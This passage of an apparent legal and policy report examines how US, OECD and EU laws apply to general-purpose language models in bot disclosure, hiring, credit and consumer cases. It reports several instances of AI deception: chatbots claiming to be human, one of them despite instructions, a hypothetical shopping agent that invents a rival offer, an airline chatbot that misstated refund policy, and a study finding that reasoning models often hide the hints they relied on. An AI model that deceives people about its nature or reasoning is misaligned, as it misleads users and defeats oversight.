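Regulators may still issue separate guidance for generative AI. The Risk.net article predicts they will, because they let banks develop their own practices before writing SR 11-7 and could now draw on those at Bank of America and Goldman Sachs. The OCC's framework could serve as a first draft. For now, the guidance excludes general-purpose models, and most banks had already bypassed it by calling their assistants productivity tools.

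## Laws on bots and video interviews in California and Illinois

California and Illinois each wrote a law that named one application of AI, whereas SR 11-7 covered almost any quantitative model a bank might use. California's Senate Bill 1001 (SB 1001), in force since July 2019, concerns bots that pass for people online. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, in force since January 2020, concerns software that analyses recorded job interviews.

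### The bot that California had in mind

State senator Robert Hertzberg introduced SB 1001 to expose automated social media accounts that posed as humans. At a hearing in April 2018, Capitol Weekly reported, he spoke about companies that build up celebrities' accounts and, "most importantly", about elections. According to a legislative analysis quoted in ABTL (2019), a trial lawyers' publication, Russian agents had posted more than 131,000 messages on Twitter. Hertzberg did not object to bots that were openly identified as bots. *The California lawmaker who wants to call a bot a bot* (Eaves, 2018) reports that his own office ran one, @Bot_Hertzberg, which reposted webcasts of legislative hearings.

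The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018) defines a bot as an "automated online account" whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person". Using a bot breaks the law only if four conditions hold:

1. Someone uses it to communicate online with another person in California.
2. The user intends to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity.
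3. The purpose is to deceive the person knowingly about the content of the communication.
4. The deception is meant to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote in an election.

A clear and conspicuous disclosure that the account is a bot removes liability. An undisclosed bot that poses as a satisfied customer to sell a fake diet pill would meet all four conditions.

Lawyers disagree about how far the law extends. The National Law Review describes it as covering only sites with at least 10 million monthly American visitors. That figure appears only in the definition of "online platform", a term the law uses only once, to exempt service providers such as web hosts. The law therefore covers a deceptive bot on a small shop's website. *California's Bolstering Online Transparency Act targets bot disclosures in elections and transactions* (Sampson and Van Eecke) says that lawyers have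 generally read the sales condition to include any customer service bot. But a bot that tracks parcels and deceives nobody is lawful without a label, though a company may well add one to be safe, since it costs almost nothing.

### Three uses of a language model

If a companion chatbot tells a user that it is human but isn't used to sell anything or influence a vote, SB 1001 doesn't apply. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410* (2025) quotes journalists who asked Max, a chef character from Meta, whether it was an AI. It answered, "I'm the real deal, baby!" But Meta displayed a notice that AI generated the messages, which might have counted as disclosure even if Max had been selling something.

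SB 1001 also does not cover people who post text written by a language model. Someone who asks a chatbot for fifty angry comments about a candidate and pastes them in by hand has an ordinary account, because each post results from her decision to publish it. Legislators had some warning of this problem, since the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2018) quoted research on partly automated ("hybrid") social media accounts, though at that time the person behind such an account still had to write the posts that weren't automated.

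It is harder to decide whether the law covers a shopping agent. Suppose a man asks one to buy a used bicycle cheaply, and it writes to a seller in Sacramento, passes for a human buyer and invents a rival offer. The law covers purchases as well as sales, so it can apply to a buyer's bot. However, it applies only if the man intended the deception, and he asked only for a good price. If the agent uses his personal account, on which he also writes to friends, the account may not count as a bot.

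The intent condition is a problem when a model misleads people without being instructed to. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025) describes a test of a customer service bot from Bland AI. The bot had instructions to disclose that it was AI, but testers easily got it to claim to be human. A business that gave those instructions would not have meant to mislead anyone. The drafters of 2018 could reasonably assume that an owner intended any false statements its bot made, because the owner had usually written the script.

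### The interview that Illinois had in mind

The Illinois law was also written with a specific use of AI in mind. Fisher Phillips' *New Privacy Protections Introduced in Illinois* (2019) mentions press coverage of HireVue, which sells video interviewing software, as part of the background. The original bill, as summarised in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act*, required employers to tell applicants that AI might analyse their "facial expressions".

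The final text no longer mentions faces but still refers to video. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Disclosure of the use of artificial intelligence analysis*, the act applies to an employer that asks applicants to record interviews and uses AI to analyse the "applicant-submitted videos". Before the interview, the employer must tell applicants about the AI, explain how it works and what general types of characteristics it uses to evaluate them, and obtain their consent.

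An employer can now transcribe a recorded interview and have a general-purpose model score the answers. The act probably covers this, since the employer is using AI to assess what the applicant said in the video. An employer could argue that the model analysed only text, but accepting that argument would let employers avoid the law by transcribing the video. If the recruiter interviews the applicant live on a video call and gives the model that transcript, the act doesn't apply because the applicant submitted no recording. It also doesn't cover an interview by typed chat or the eighty CVs in the earlier example. The model may give the same answers the same score in all three kinds of interview, but the employer has to ask for consent only from the applicant who recorded a video.

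The duty to explain is also harder to carry out with a general-purpose model. The maker of a tool that scores faces and voices can list what the tool measures, such as smiles or speaking speed. An employer that uses a language model can list the criteria in its prompt, but it can't be sure that the applicant's grammar or accent-related transcription errors didn't affect the score. Because the act requires an explanation of only the "general types" of characteristics, the employer could probably comply by naming its criteria. The applicant would learn those criteria, which may differ from what affected the score.

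### Little sign of enforcement

SB 1001 gives private individuals no right to sue. The state Attorney General can enforce it through California's unfair competition law, with fines of up to $2,500 per violation. It is unclear whether the Attorney General has ever done so. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's 2025 analysis discusses the law at some length without mentioning a case. *A New Law Makes Bots Identify Themselves*, an essay on the law's weaknesses, argues that the state isn't equipped to identify bots and finds no sudden increase in labelled accounts on Twitter after the law passed.

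The legislature had dropped the provisions most likely to help. According to Epiq, a legal services company, these would have required platforms to let users report bots, investigate within 72 hours and give the Attorney General details. The digital rights group EFF opposed part of the original bill because it could lead platforms to censor lawful human speech. That fear was reasonable, since angry users could have reported each other as bots. But without reports, a prosecutor has to find an account that was designed to look human and then prove what its owner intended.

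Language models make the first task harder. The Assembly committee cites a study in which researchers used models such as ChatGPT to run accounts that the platforms neither detected nor removed. There is also no well-known case under the Illinois video act. Employers and website owners may still have complied out of caution, but that would leave little public evidence.

### The failed repair of SB 1001

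In 2025 Assembly member Lori Wilson tried to fix the California law with a bill, AB 410, that would have removed the conditions about sales and votes. Anyone using a bot to communicate autonomously would have had to make sure that it identified itself as a bot at the start, answered truthfully when asked whether it was human, and didn't mislead people about being a bot. Public prosecutors could have sought $1,000 per violation.

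The bill would have covered the companion from Fresno and the agent buying a bicycle if a reasonable person could mistake them for humans. It would not have covered the woman pasting in fifty comments, because Wilson agreed to exempt bots under human oversight. That exemption makes sense for a doctor who checks a drafted message before sending it, but it also shows how hard it is to write a disclosure rule for text that a machine writes and a person publishes.

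EFF objected that a general duty to disclose, unlike one limited to deceptive bots, would violate the constitutional right to free speech. The Assembly committee replied that older bots delivered messages people had written, whereas a language model's developers don't determine its output, so that output has a weaker connection to human speech. The committee conceded that some bots might follow a person's message closely enough for the right to apply.

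AB 410, which Microsoft supported, passed the Assembly 77 to 2. LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025) records that a committee held the bill on 29 August 2025, so SB 1001 kept its original text.

### A new law for companions

Six weeks later, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a separate law on companion chatbots. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers AI systems that give human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs". The definition depends on what the system can do, so developers can't use a disclaimer to avoid it as easily as they can avoid the American medical device rules. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, conclude that the law probably covers some general-purpose chatbots.

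One exemption covers bots used "only" for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance. A general chatbot can write a spreadsheet formula and then discuss a divorce, so its operator will struggle to show that people use it only for those purposes. The exemption still assumes that a bot has a fixed purpose, which favours makers of narrow products.

SB 243 also replaces the intent requirement with an easier test, under which the operator must give notice that a chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it is. This helps with a companion that has a name and a life story, but adds less for ChatGPT, which most users already know is a machine. For operators of general chatbots, the more important duty is to maintain a protocol that keeps the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content and refers users at risk to crisis services.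 People injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The legislature strengthened the rules for children within a year. Newsom signed SB 1119, or Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. It is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). OpenAI supported the law. SB 300, another proposal to amend SB 243, stalled at the end of August.

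Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), operators must determine users' ages or apply the children's protections to everyone. By default, children may chat for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from telling a child that it is human, conscious or capable of emotion. They must also take reasonable measures to stop it from trying to diagnose or treat a child, unless it is designed for that and the FDA regulates it as a device. These rules narrow the gap that the intended-use test leaves for children in California.

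The transition from SB 243 to Adam's Law seems to contain a mistake. When Adam's Law takes effect on 1 January 2027, it deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, including a reminder every three hours to take a break. The duties that replace them do not start until 1 July. For those six months, the general notice and the suicide protocol will remain, but the text appears to leave children without either law's specific protections.

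### A new law for hiring

Illinois also left its video act in place and passed a broader law, HB 3773, in 2024. The bill began as a limit on "predictive data analytics", according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 3773* (2024). The version that passed covered artificial intelligence and defined generative AI separately. Since January 2026, state civil rights law has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect on a protected group, and from using it in employment decisions without giving notice.

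The law firm Ogletree describes the definition as covering any machine-based system whose outputs influence employment decisions, with no specific exemptions. It therefore includes the chatbot a recruiter uses to rank eighty CVs, if Illinois law covers her employer. The employer can give notice only if it knows she is using the chatbot. Canadian departments have the same difficulty with officers who paste files into chatbots.

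| Use of a language model | Law from before 2020 | Later law |
|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbot that sells nothing | SB 1001 does not reach it | SB 243 does |
| Person posting model-written text | SB 1001 does not reach it | SB 243 does not |
| Shopping agent posing as a human buyer | SB 1001 reaches it only if the user meant to deceive | SB 243 probably does not |
| Scoring a transcript of a recorded interview | The video act probably does | HB 3773 does |
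| Scoring a transcript of a live interview | The video act does not reach it | HB 3773 does |

HB 3773 is easier to enforce than SB 1001 because people can file a charge with the state or sue, as SHRM's *Illinois Amends the Human Rights Act* explains. But its notice requirement is less demanding than the video act's explanation and consent requirements. J. J. Keller, a compliance company, says the Illinois Department of Human Rights is expected to decide what a notice must contain.

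### Why the narrow laws survive

California's SB 1001 still works against an undisclosed bot that deceives people to make a sale or win votes, and Illinois's video interview act still works for recorded interviews. Most uses of language models fall outside both laws. That gives courts no reason to strike either one down, since a law can be valid even if it covers only part of a problem.

SB 1001 was worded narrowly partly so that it would survive a legal challenge. The Assembly committee had raised significant free speech concerns in 2018, and a ban on commercial and electoral deception is easier to defend in court than a duty on every bot. The narrow wording left gaps even before language models arrived. Techdirt's *California's War On 'Bots' Could Be A Steep Uphill Climb* traces the bill to fake accounts that attacked Hertzberg over his proposal for bail reform. Those attacks were not commercial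 and concerned a bill in the legislature, so his law would probably not cover them unless they were also meant to influence an election.

Narrow wording also makes it easier for employers to tell whether a law applies to them. An Illinois employer knows whether it asks applicants for videos, while under HB 3773 it has to find out which of its ordinary office programs influence a hiring decision. But the video act protects applicants only while employers keep using the method it describes. If an employer switches from recordings to live calls for convenience, the act no longer applies, even though the employer was not trying to evade it.

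## The OECD definition of AI and the first draft of the EU AI Act

The California and Illinois laws each covered one application of AI, but a law about AI in general has to define AI. The EU took much of its definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies. The OECD wrote its definition in 2019 and revised it a year after ChatGPT appeared. The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 was much harder to fix than the definition, because it based the rules for each system on its intended purpose, and a general-purpose model may not have one.

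### Five changes to one definition

The OECD's definition is part of its AI principles, which governments adopted as a recommendation in May 2019. The OECD defined an "AI system" rather than AI because a system is easier for policymakers to act on. Its members approved new wording for the definition on 8 November 2023.

| 2019 | 2023 | The OECD's reason |
|---|---|---|
| "human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | Some systems learn their objectives |
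| No mention of input | The system "infers, from the input it receives", how to generate outputs | Input from people or machines is important to how a system works |
| "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | The same list with "content" added | To make clear that generative AI falls under the principles |
| "real or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" | Virtual environments are real too |
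| "varying levels of autonomy" | Autonomy and "adaptiveness after deployment" | Some systems keep changing in use, such as voice recognition that adapts to its user |

The OECD gives ChatGPT as an example of a system with implicit objectives, meaning objectives that nobody programs in directly. The model acquires them partly by imitating human text and partly from human feedback, in which people judge its answers and further training favours the ones they prefer. Under the 2019 wording, a company could have argued that such a system has no "human-defined objectives" and therefore isn't AI, but the argument would have been weak because people write the text, judge the answers and type the prompts.

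Adding the word "content" was even less necessary, because the OECD itself says that content is technically a kind of prediction, recommendation or decision, all of which were already on the old list. The 2019 definition probably covered language models, and the amendment mainly removed doubt. The OECD also wanted its definition to match the laws that the EU and Japan were preparing. The final AI Act uses nearly the same words.

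This was an easy repair because the definition doesn't depend on what a system is for.

### A draft modelled on product law

The European Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021) followed the method the EU has long used to regulate toys, lifts and medical devices. The manufacturer decides what its product is for, checks it against the safety requirements for that kind of product, and puts a CE mark on it. The manufacturer can usually show that the product meets the requirements by following technical standards.

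The Commission sorted uses of AI into four tiers. It proposed to ban a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities. Systems for certain sensitive uses would be classed as high-risk and have to meet detailed requirements on data, testing, documentation and human oversight. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a web page on the current law, gives CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples. Chatbots and deepfake generators would need a notice, and everything else, such as spam filters, would have no new duties.

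Under the draft, a system's risk tier depended on the purpose its provider intended for it. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The intended purpose is the use the provider describes in the system's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation, much as in medical device law.

The draft also gave the provider most of the duties. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *EU proposes new artificial intelligence regulation* (2021), which describes a version from just before publication, lists quality management, technical documentation, logs, a conformity assessment (a check that the system meets the requirements), registration and corrective action. The deployer, whom the draft called the "user", mainly had to follow the instructions and monitor the system.

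This division suits conventional hiring software, whose maker knows its use and can test it before selling it.

### Why a general chatbot had no high-risk duties

The Commission's draft definition accounted for generative AI by listing "content" among the outputs, two years before the OECD did. The Commission also expected the technology to change. Its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021), available on EU Monitor, calls AI "a fast evolving family of technologies". The Commission therefore asked for powers to add new techniques to the definition and new uses to the high-risk list, but neither power helps with a system that has no particular use.

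The draft would have treated the chatbot that ranked eighty job applicants as a general assistant, because its developer sold it as one. General assistance wasn't on the high-risk list, so the developer would only have had to make sure people knew they were talking to a machine. The underlying language model had no risk tier, because it doesn't interact with users until somebody builds a product on it.

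The draft's rule for people who repurpose a system applied only if the system was already high-risk. An employer that turned a credit-scoring system into a hiring tool would have become its provider, but an employer that did the same with a general chatbot would not, at least on a literal reading, even though applicants needed the protection just as much.

Under the first draft of the EU AI Act, a software company that built a CV-screening product on a general-purpose language model would have been the provider of a high-risk system. It would have had to document training data and design choices that only the model's developer knew about, and the developer would have had no duty to help.

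### Four attempts at a repair

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, made the first attempt to fix this. In November 2021 its Slovenian presidency proposed that selling a general-purpose system should not by itself bring the system under the Act. Whoever gave the system a regulated purpose would count as its provider. This would have covered the recruiter's employer, but it would have exempted the developer and given companies further down the chain duties they couldn't carry out.

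The governments' agreed position of 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, would instead have made the developer of a general-purpose system meet the high-risk requirements if the system might be used for a high-risk purpose. The requirements would have applied once the Commission had adapted them in a later act. Almost any language model might be used to rank job applicants, which is a high-risk purpose, so the rule would have covered nearly all of them.

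The developer could avoid the obligations by excluding every high-risk use in its instructions, as long as it did so in good faith and didn't have sufficient reason to expect misuse. This is stricter than the American device rules, under which a developer can rely largely on a disclaimer, though authorities would have had to argue about what each developer expected.

The European Parliament adopted its text on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. The text dropped intended purpose as the trigger for regulating "foundation models" and gave their developers duties regardless of how the models were used. Developers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks, check their data, test and document their models, and register them. For generative models, they would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

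In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for models. They argued that the risk lies in how people apply AI, and proposed that developers follow codes of conduct and publish model cards, at first without sanctions. France and Germany also had young companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, that the Parliament's rules would have affected. The argument about applications is serious, but model cards were a poor way to address the risks of how AI is applied because they had already become vague about uses.

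The negotiators reached a compromise on 8 December 2023. All developers of general-purpose models would have fairly light duties, and those whose models posed "systemic risk" would have more. The Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and presumes that a model poses it if training used more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

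### Who has which duties

The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current text of the Act with recent changes marked. The Act defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and its ability to perform many distinct tasks competently, regardless of how the developer sells it. A general-purpose system, such as a chatbot, is a product based on such a model. The developer of the model can therefore have duties even if it never declares a use for it.

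| Role | Example | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | The developer of the language model | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training data |
| The same, with systemic risk | The developer of one of the most advanced models | Also testing, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, cybersecurity |
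| Provider of a high-risk system | A company selling a CV-screening product built on the model | Risk management, data quality, documentation, design for human oversight, conformity assessment |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | An employer that buys the screening product | Following the instructions, competent oversight, monitoring, keeping logs, informing applicants |

The company with the screening product benefits most from the fix, because the developer must now explain the model's capabilities and limitations to it. This duty replaces the assumption that one organisation knows everything. The developer's documentation must also describe the model's intended tasks and the kinds of systems it can go into. A broad description is acceptable because the developer's duties no longer depend on it.

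The Act also depends less than GDPR Article 22 on finding a moment of decision. It lists software that filters or evaluates job applicants as high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final choice. It exempts some systems that only do preparatory work, but not if they profile people. Ranking applicants is profiling, but a tool that only shortens their CVs may qualify for the exemption, so the high-risk rules, like Article 22, may not cover summaries.

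### When a deployer becomes a provider

Nobody in the table sold the recruiter a hiring tool. Article 25 of the Act covers her case by treating other companies as providers in three situations. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 25 Responsibilities Along the AI Value Chain* gives the first two as putting one's own name or trademark on a high-risk system and substantially modifying one. The third, which was not in the 2021 draft, is changing the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose system, so that it becomes high-risk.

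The employer whose recruiter ranks eighty CVs with a general chatbot appears to do that. An afternoon's use of the chatbot would then give the employer a manufacturer's duties, including risk management, technical documentation, a conformity assessment and registration in an EU database.

The employer could ask the developer for help. Under Article 25, the original provider must normally give the new provider the necessary information and reasonable technical access, but not if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. A developer can put this restriction in its terms of use, and an employer that ignores it must then document the model without being able to inspect it.

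It's also uncertain whether the employer has changed the purpose. If the developer advertises its chatbot for "any task at work" and its terms allow use in hiring, the developer may itself have declared a high-risk purpose, which would make it the provider. If its terms forbid use in hiring, the employer has more clearly changed the purpose. Many terms will fall in between. Treating the recruiter's employer as the provider closes the gap in the draft in theory, but most employers couldn't carry out a provider's duties. Their realistic options are to buy a product made for hiring or to forbid staff to use chatbots for it, though a ban is hard to enforce.

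### The model rules since August 2026

The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, though developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reports that the rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

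Most large developers rely on a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Independent experts wrote the code with contributions from companies and civil society groups. It covers transparency, copyright and safety. In summer 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

The Code has less legal force than a technical standard. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission presents the Code as comparable to such a standard, but only a harmonised standard creates a presumption that a company has met the law. The Commission has not yet requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models. A developer can cite its compliance with the Code in its defence, but the Commission could still find a breach.

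### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply on the same day in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which Parliament adopted on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. This law is separate from the similarly named proposal to amend the GDPR. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the duties for the listed uses, including hiring and credit, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028.

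The official reason for the delay is that standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk AI, which covers quality management. The delay has little to do with language models, since makers of conventional credit-scoring software were waiting for the same standards.

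But the postponement has a particular effect on language models because it includes Article 25, the rule that connects a general chatbot to a high-risk use. The rules for developers are enforceable in the meantime. Under the AI Act, the recruiter's employer has almost no duties towards the eighty applicants until December 2027.

It has also relaxed one of the few rules that applied regardless of a system's purpose. Employers previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who work with AI had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Now they must take measures to support AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level. The earlier rule could have affected the recruiter herself, for instance through training on how far to trust a chatbot's ranking.

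Some hiring products may avoid the high-risk rules for longer. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a system before the cut-off date, it may keep selling further units without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A significant change is easy to identify in a machine with fixed software. But if a provider replaces the language model inside a screening product every few months, the authorities will have to decide which replacements count as significant changes, as Canadian departments already must.

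Another amendment now lets deployers use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias when this is strictly necessary and they follow safeguards. The employer could therefore check whether a chatbot ranks applicants from one group lower, but this provision does not require it to.

Supervision of these systems is also split. The Commission's AI Office supervises most systems whose provider, or another company in the same corporate group, made the underlying model. National authorities supervise most other systems and the employers that use them. For the recruiter's chatbot, the Commission would supervise the developer and a national authority would supervise her employer, so neither would have the full picture unless they shared information.

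### Does the added chapter fit?

The Parliament's briefing describes the Act as regulating systems by risk and models by capability. Critics of the added chapter can object that a model's capability doesn't always match the risk of a particular use. A small, old language model may pose no systemic risk and still rank female applicants below male ones, while one of the most advanced may only correct spelling in a given office. The developer's basic duties cover documentation and copyright, and the extra ones cover large-scale dangers. None of them specifically requires a test for the use that affects a particular applicant.

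The French, German and Italian objection supports the same conclusion, but their solution would have made this problem worse. If binding rules had covered only applications, the company building a screening product would again have been responsible for a model whose developer had no obligations to it.

*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues instead that the demands on high-risk systems are excessive. It calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" because they move the deadlines without lightening the duties enough. This criticism applies to conventional systems as much as to language models. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) warns companies not to treat the delay as a general pause.

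The timing supports the chapter's defenders, because the EU amended the Act before any of its duties applied. No company had to comply with rules written for the wrong kind of system, and no court had to interpret those rules more broadly to make them fit. This was partly luck, because if the Council and Parliament had agreed on the 2021 draft within a year, the Act would have been finished before ChatGPT was released and would have included no duties for the underlying model.

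The fix works well for companies that build products on someone else's model, but badly for staff who use a general assistant directly. This is because the Act still requires a provider that has specified an intended purpose, and if there is none, it treats the employer as the provider.

The Omnibus itself takes another approach in banning AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, and a provider can break it without intending that use if such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. But the same law still uses intended purpose elsewhere. It counts a component as a safety component if it has a "safety function", meaning that its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger people or property.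 The second ground doesn't depend on what the provider intends.

A foreseeability test would suit hiring in one respect, since any developer can foresee that recruiters will ask a chatbot to rank applicants. But it would be harder to enforce for hiring than for forbidden images, because an official can recognise a forbidden image on sight but would need hundreds of rankings to show that a chatbot discriminates.

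## Laws that apply without naming AI: discrimination, consumer protection and liability

EU lawmakers had to rework the draft AI Act because it sorted systems by intended purpose. Many older laws don't depend on what kind of system a company uses. They forbid an outcome, such as discrimination in hiring, or impose duties within a relationship, such as that between a lender and a borrower. If these laws had also stopped working when language models arrived, the cause would more likely be the models than how regulators wrote AI rules.

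### Hiring: Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty with a finance degree, and he has anxiety and depression. By his account, he began applying in 2017 for what became more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software, and all of them rejected him. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Another was for a job much like the contract work he was already doing for the same company. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

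The federal laws he relied on date from 1964, 1967 and 1990 and prohibit employers from discriminating by race, age or disability. Workday argued that it was only a software vendor. But the laws define an employer to include "any agent" of one, and Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the case continue on that basis in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). She held that a company can be an agent if employers delegate a traditional hiring function to it, such as rejecting applicants, whether people or software then do the work.

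Lin asked Workday about a hypothetical vendor that secretly sets its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers using the tool don't know about the setting, so they can't be liable for intentional discrimination, and on Workday's reading the vendor wouldn't be liable either. Workday wanted to leave such gaps to Congress. Lin saw "no need to wait for a legislative fix", because Congress had already included agents in the law.

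A software supplier is not always an employer's agent. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out applicants over forty, the spreadsheet's maker has no part in the choice. A general chatbot can rank applicants, as Workday's tools allegedly do, but its developer sells it for general use, like a spreadsheet, and could argue that no employer delegated hiring to it. A rejected applicant may not need to settle this question, because she can sue the employer over its own selection methods.

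She would still have to prove her case. Lin dismissed Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination but kept his claim of disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group. To win, he must show a significant disparity, identify the practice and show that it caused the disparity. In 2024 he only had to make these points plausible, and Lin found that he had, based on the number and timing of his rejections and his allegations about biased training data and personality tests.

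Suppose forty of the recruiter's eighty applicants were women, and three of them made the chatbot's top ten. A ranking that ignored sex would put three or fewer women there about one time in six, so this result is very weak evidence of discrimination. If the same thing happened across thirty similar vacancies, women would hold 90 of the top 300 places instead of about 150, and chance would be very unlikely to explain the gap. But an applicant sees only her own rejection, and a recruiter who works in a chat window may not keep the rankings.

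In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed other applicants to join Mobley's age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that in June 2026 she also let claims under California law proceed, and a claim that the software screens out disabled people through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment. A language model's output could depend on such a gap even if nobody had listed it as a criterion.

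On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the age group and to refuse the nationwide classes the plaintiffs want for race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined. Workday also says applicants reported the same rejection or silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

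That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because people who join such a suit have mostly been rejected wherever they applied. A better test would compare how often older and younger applicants pass with the feature on and off. The plaintiffs' expert couldn't do this for age because the data from Workday contained no ages. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

### Credit: the reasons for a refusal

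Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must state the specific principal reasons, and these must be factors it actually used. It can't just say that the applicant did not reach the qualifying score. But it doesn't have to explain why a factor counted against the applicant, so the duty is less demanding than the GDPR's right to an explanation.

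The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer credit, applied this duty to AI without changing the rule. Six months before ChatGPT was released, it told lenders in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that they may not use a model so complex that they can't give accurate reasons. A lender may use a second method to explain the model afterwards, but must be able to check that the explanation is accurate.

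Another CFPB circular, issued in September 2023 and later printed in the Federal Register (CFPB, 2024), covered the checklist of reasons on the bureau's sample form. A lender may not tick the closest item if it isn't the real reason. For example, if an algorithm rejects an applicant because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" is probably not an adequate reason to give.

Neither circular is in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both among the 67 documents the agency withdrew on 12 May 2025. The National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation* points out that the notice didn't dispute what any of them said. The agency had decided to stop issuing guidance in general. The circulars had only interpreted the act and Regulation B, so withdrawing them didn't remove the duty to give reasons.

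The CFPB has since weakened a different protection. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that the regulation stopped recognising disparate impact claims, the kind Mobley is bringing in employment, on 21 July 2026. The NCLC lists two other major changes, neither concerning refusal notices, and reports a pending lawsuit against the amendment. Refusal notices now matter more, because a false or odd reason may be an applicant's best evidence of deliberate discrimination.

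If a bank asks a language model why it recommended refusing a loan, the answer may not be the real reason, as with the chatbot's ranking of job applicants. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by slipping hints into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet relied on a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for DeepSeek's R1. Newer models may do better, but the bank would need evidence that its own model does.

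The bank could run the loan file 20 times with the applicant's missed payments and 20 times without them. If the model recommends refusal 19 times with them and three times without them, the missed payments were probably a principal reason. A file with fifty facts would take far more runs to test, because some facts matter only in combination. A simpler design is to use the language model only to copy income, debts and missed payments into a form, and a conventional scoring model to make the decision. The reasons then come from the scoring model, and the language model's errors are limited to the facts it copies.

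An applicant can correct a wrong fact if she sees it. If a notice cites missed payments and she never missed one, she will notice the error, but "excessive obligations in relation to income" doesn't reveal that the model's output added an extra zero to a figure. Colorado's amended AI law would help. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that from 1 January 2027 banks must disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse them, and let them correct mistakes.

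### Misrepresentation: Moffatt v. Air Canada

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could book at full price and claim the reduced fare within 90 days. He flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back, but the airline refused the refund because its policy excluded claims made after travel. The chatbot had linked to the page containing that policy.

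Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. To prove negligent misrepresentation, he had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that it had carelessly made a false or misleading statement, and that he had lost money by reasonably relying on it. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 the tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It also saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the site against another. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

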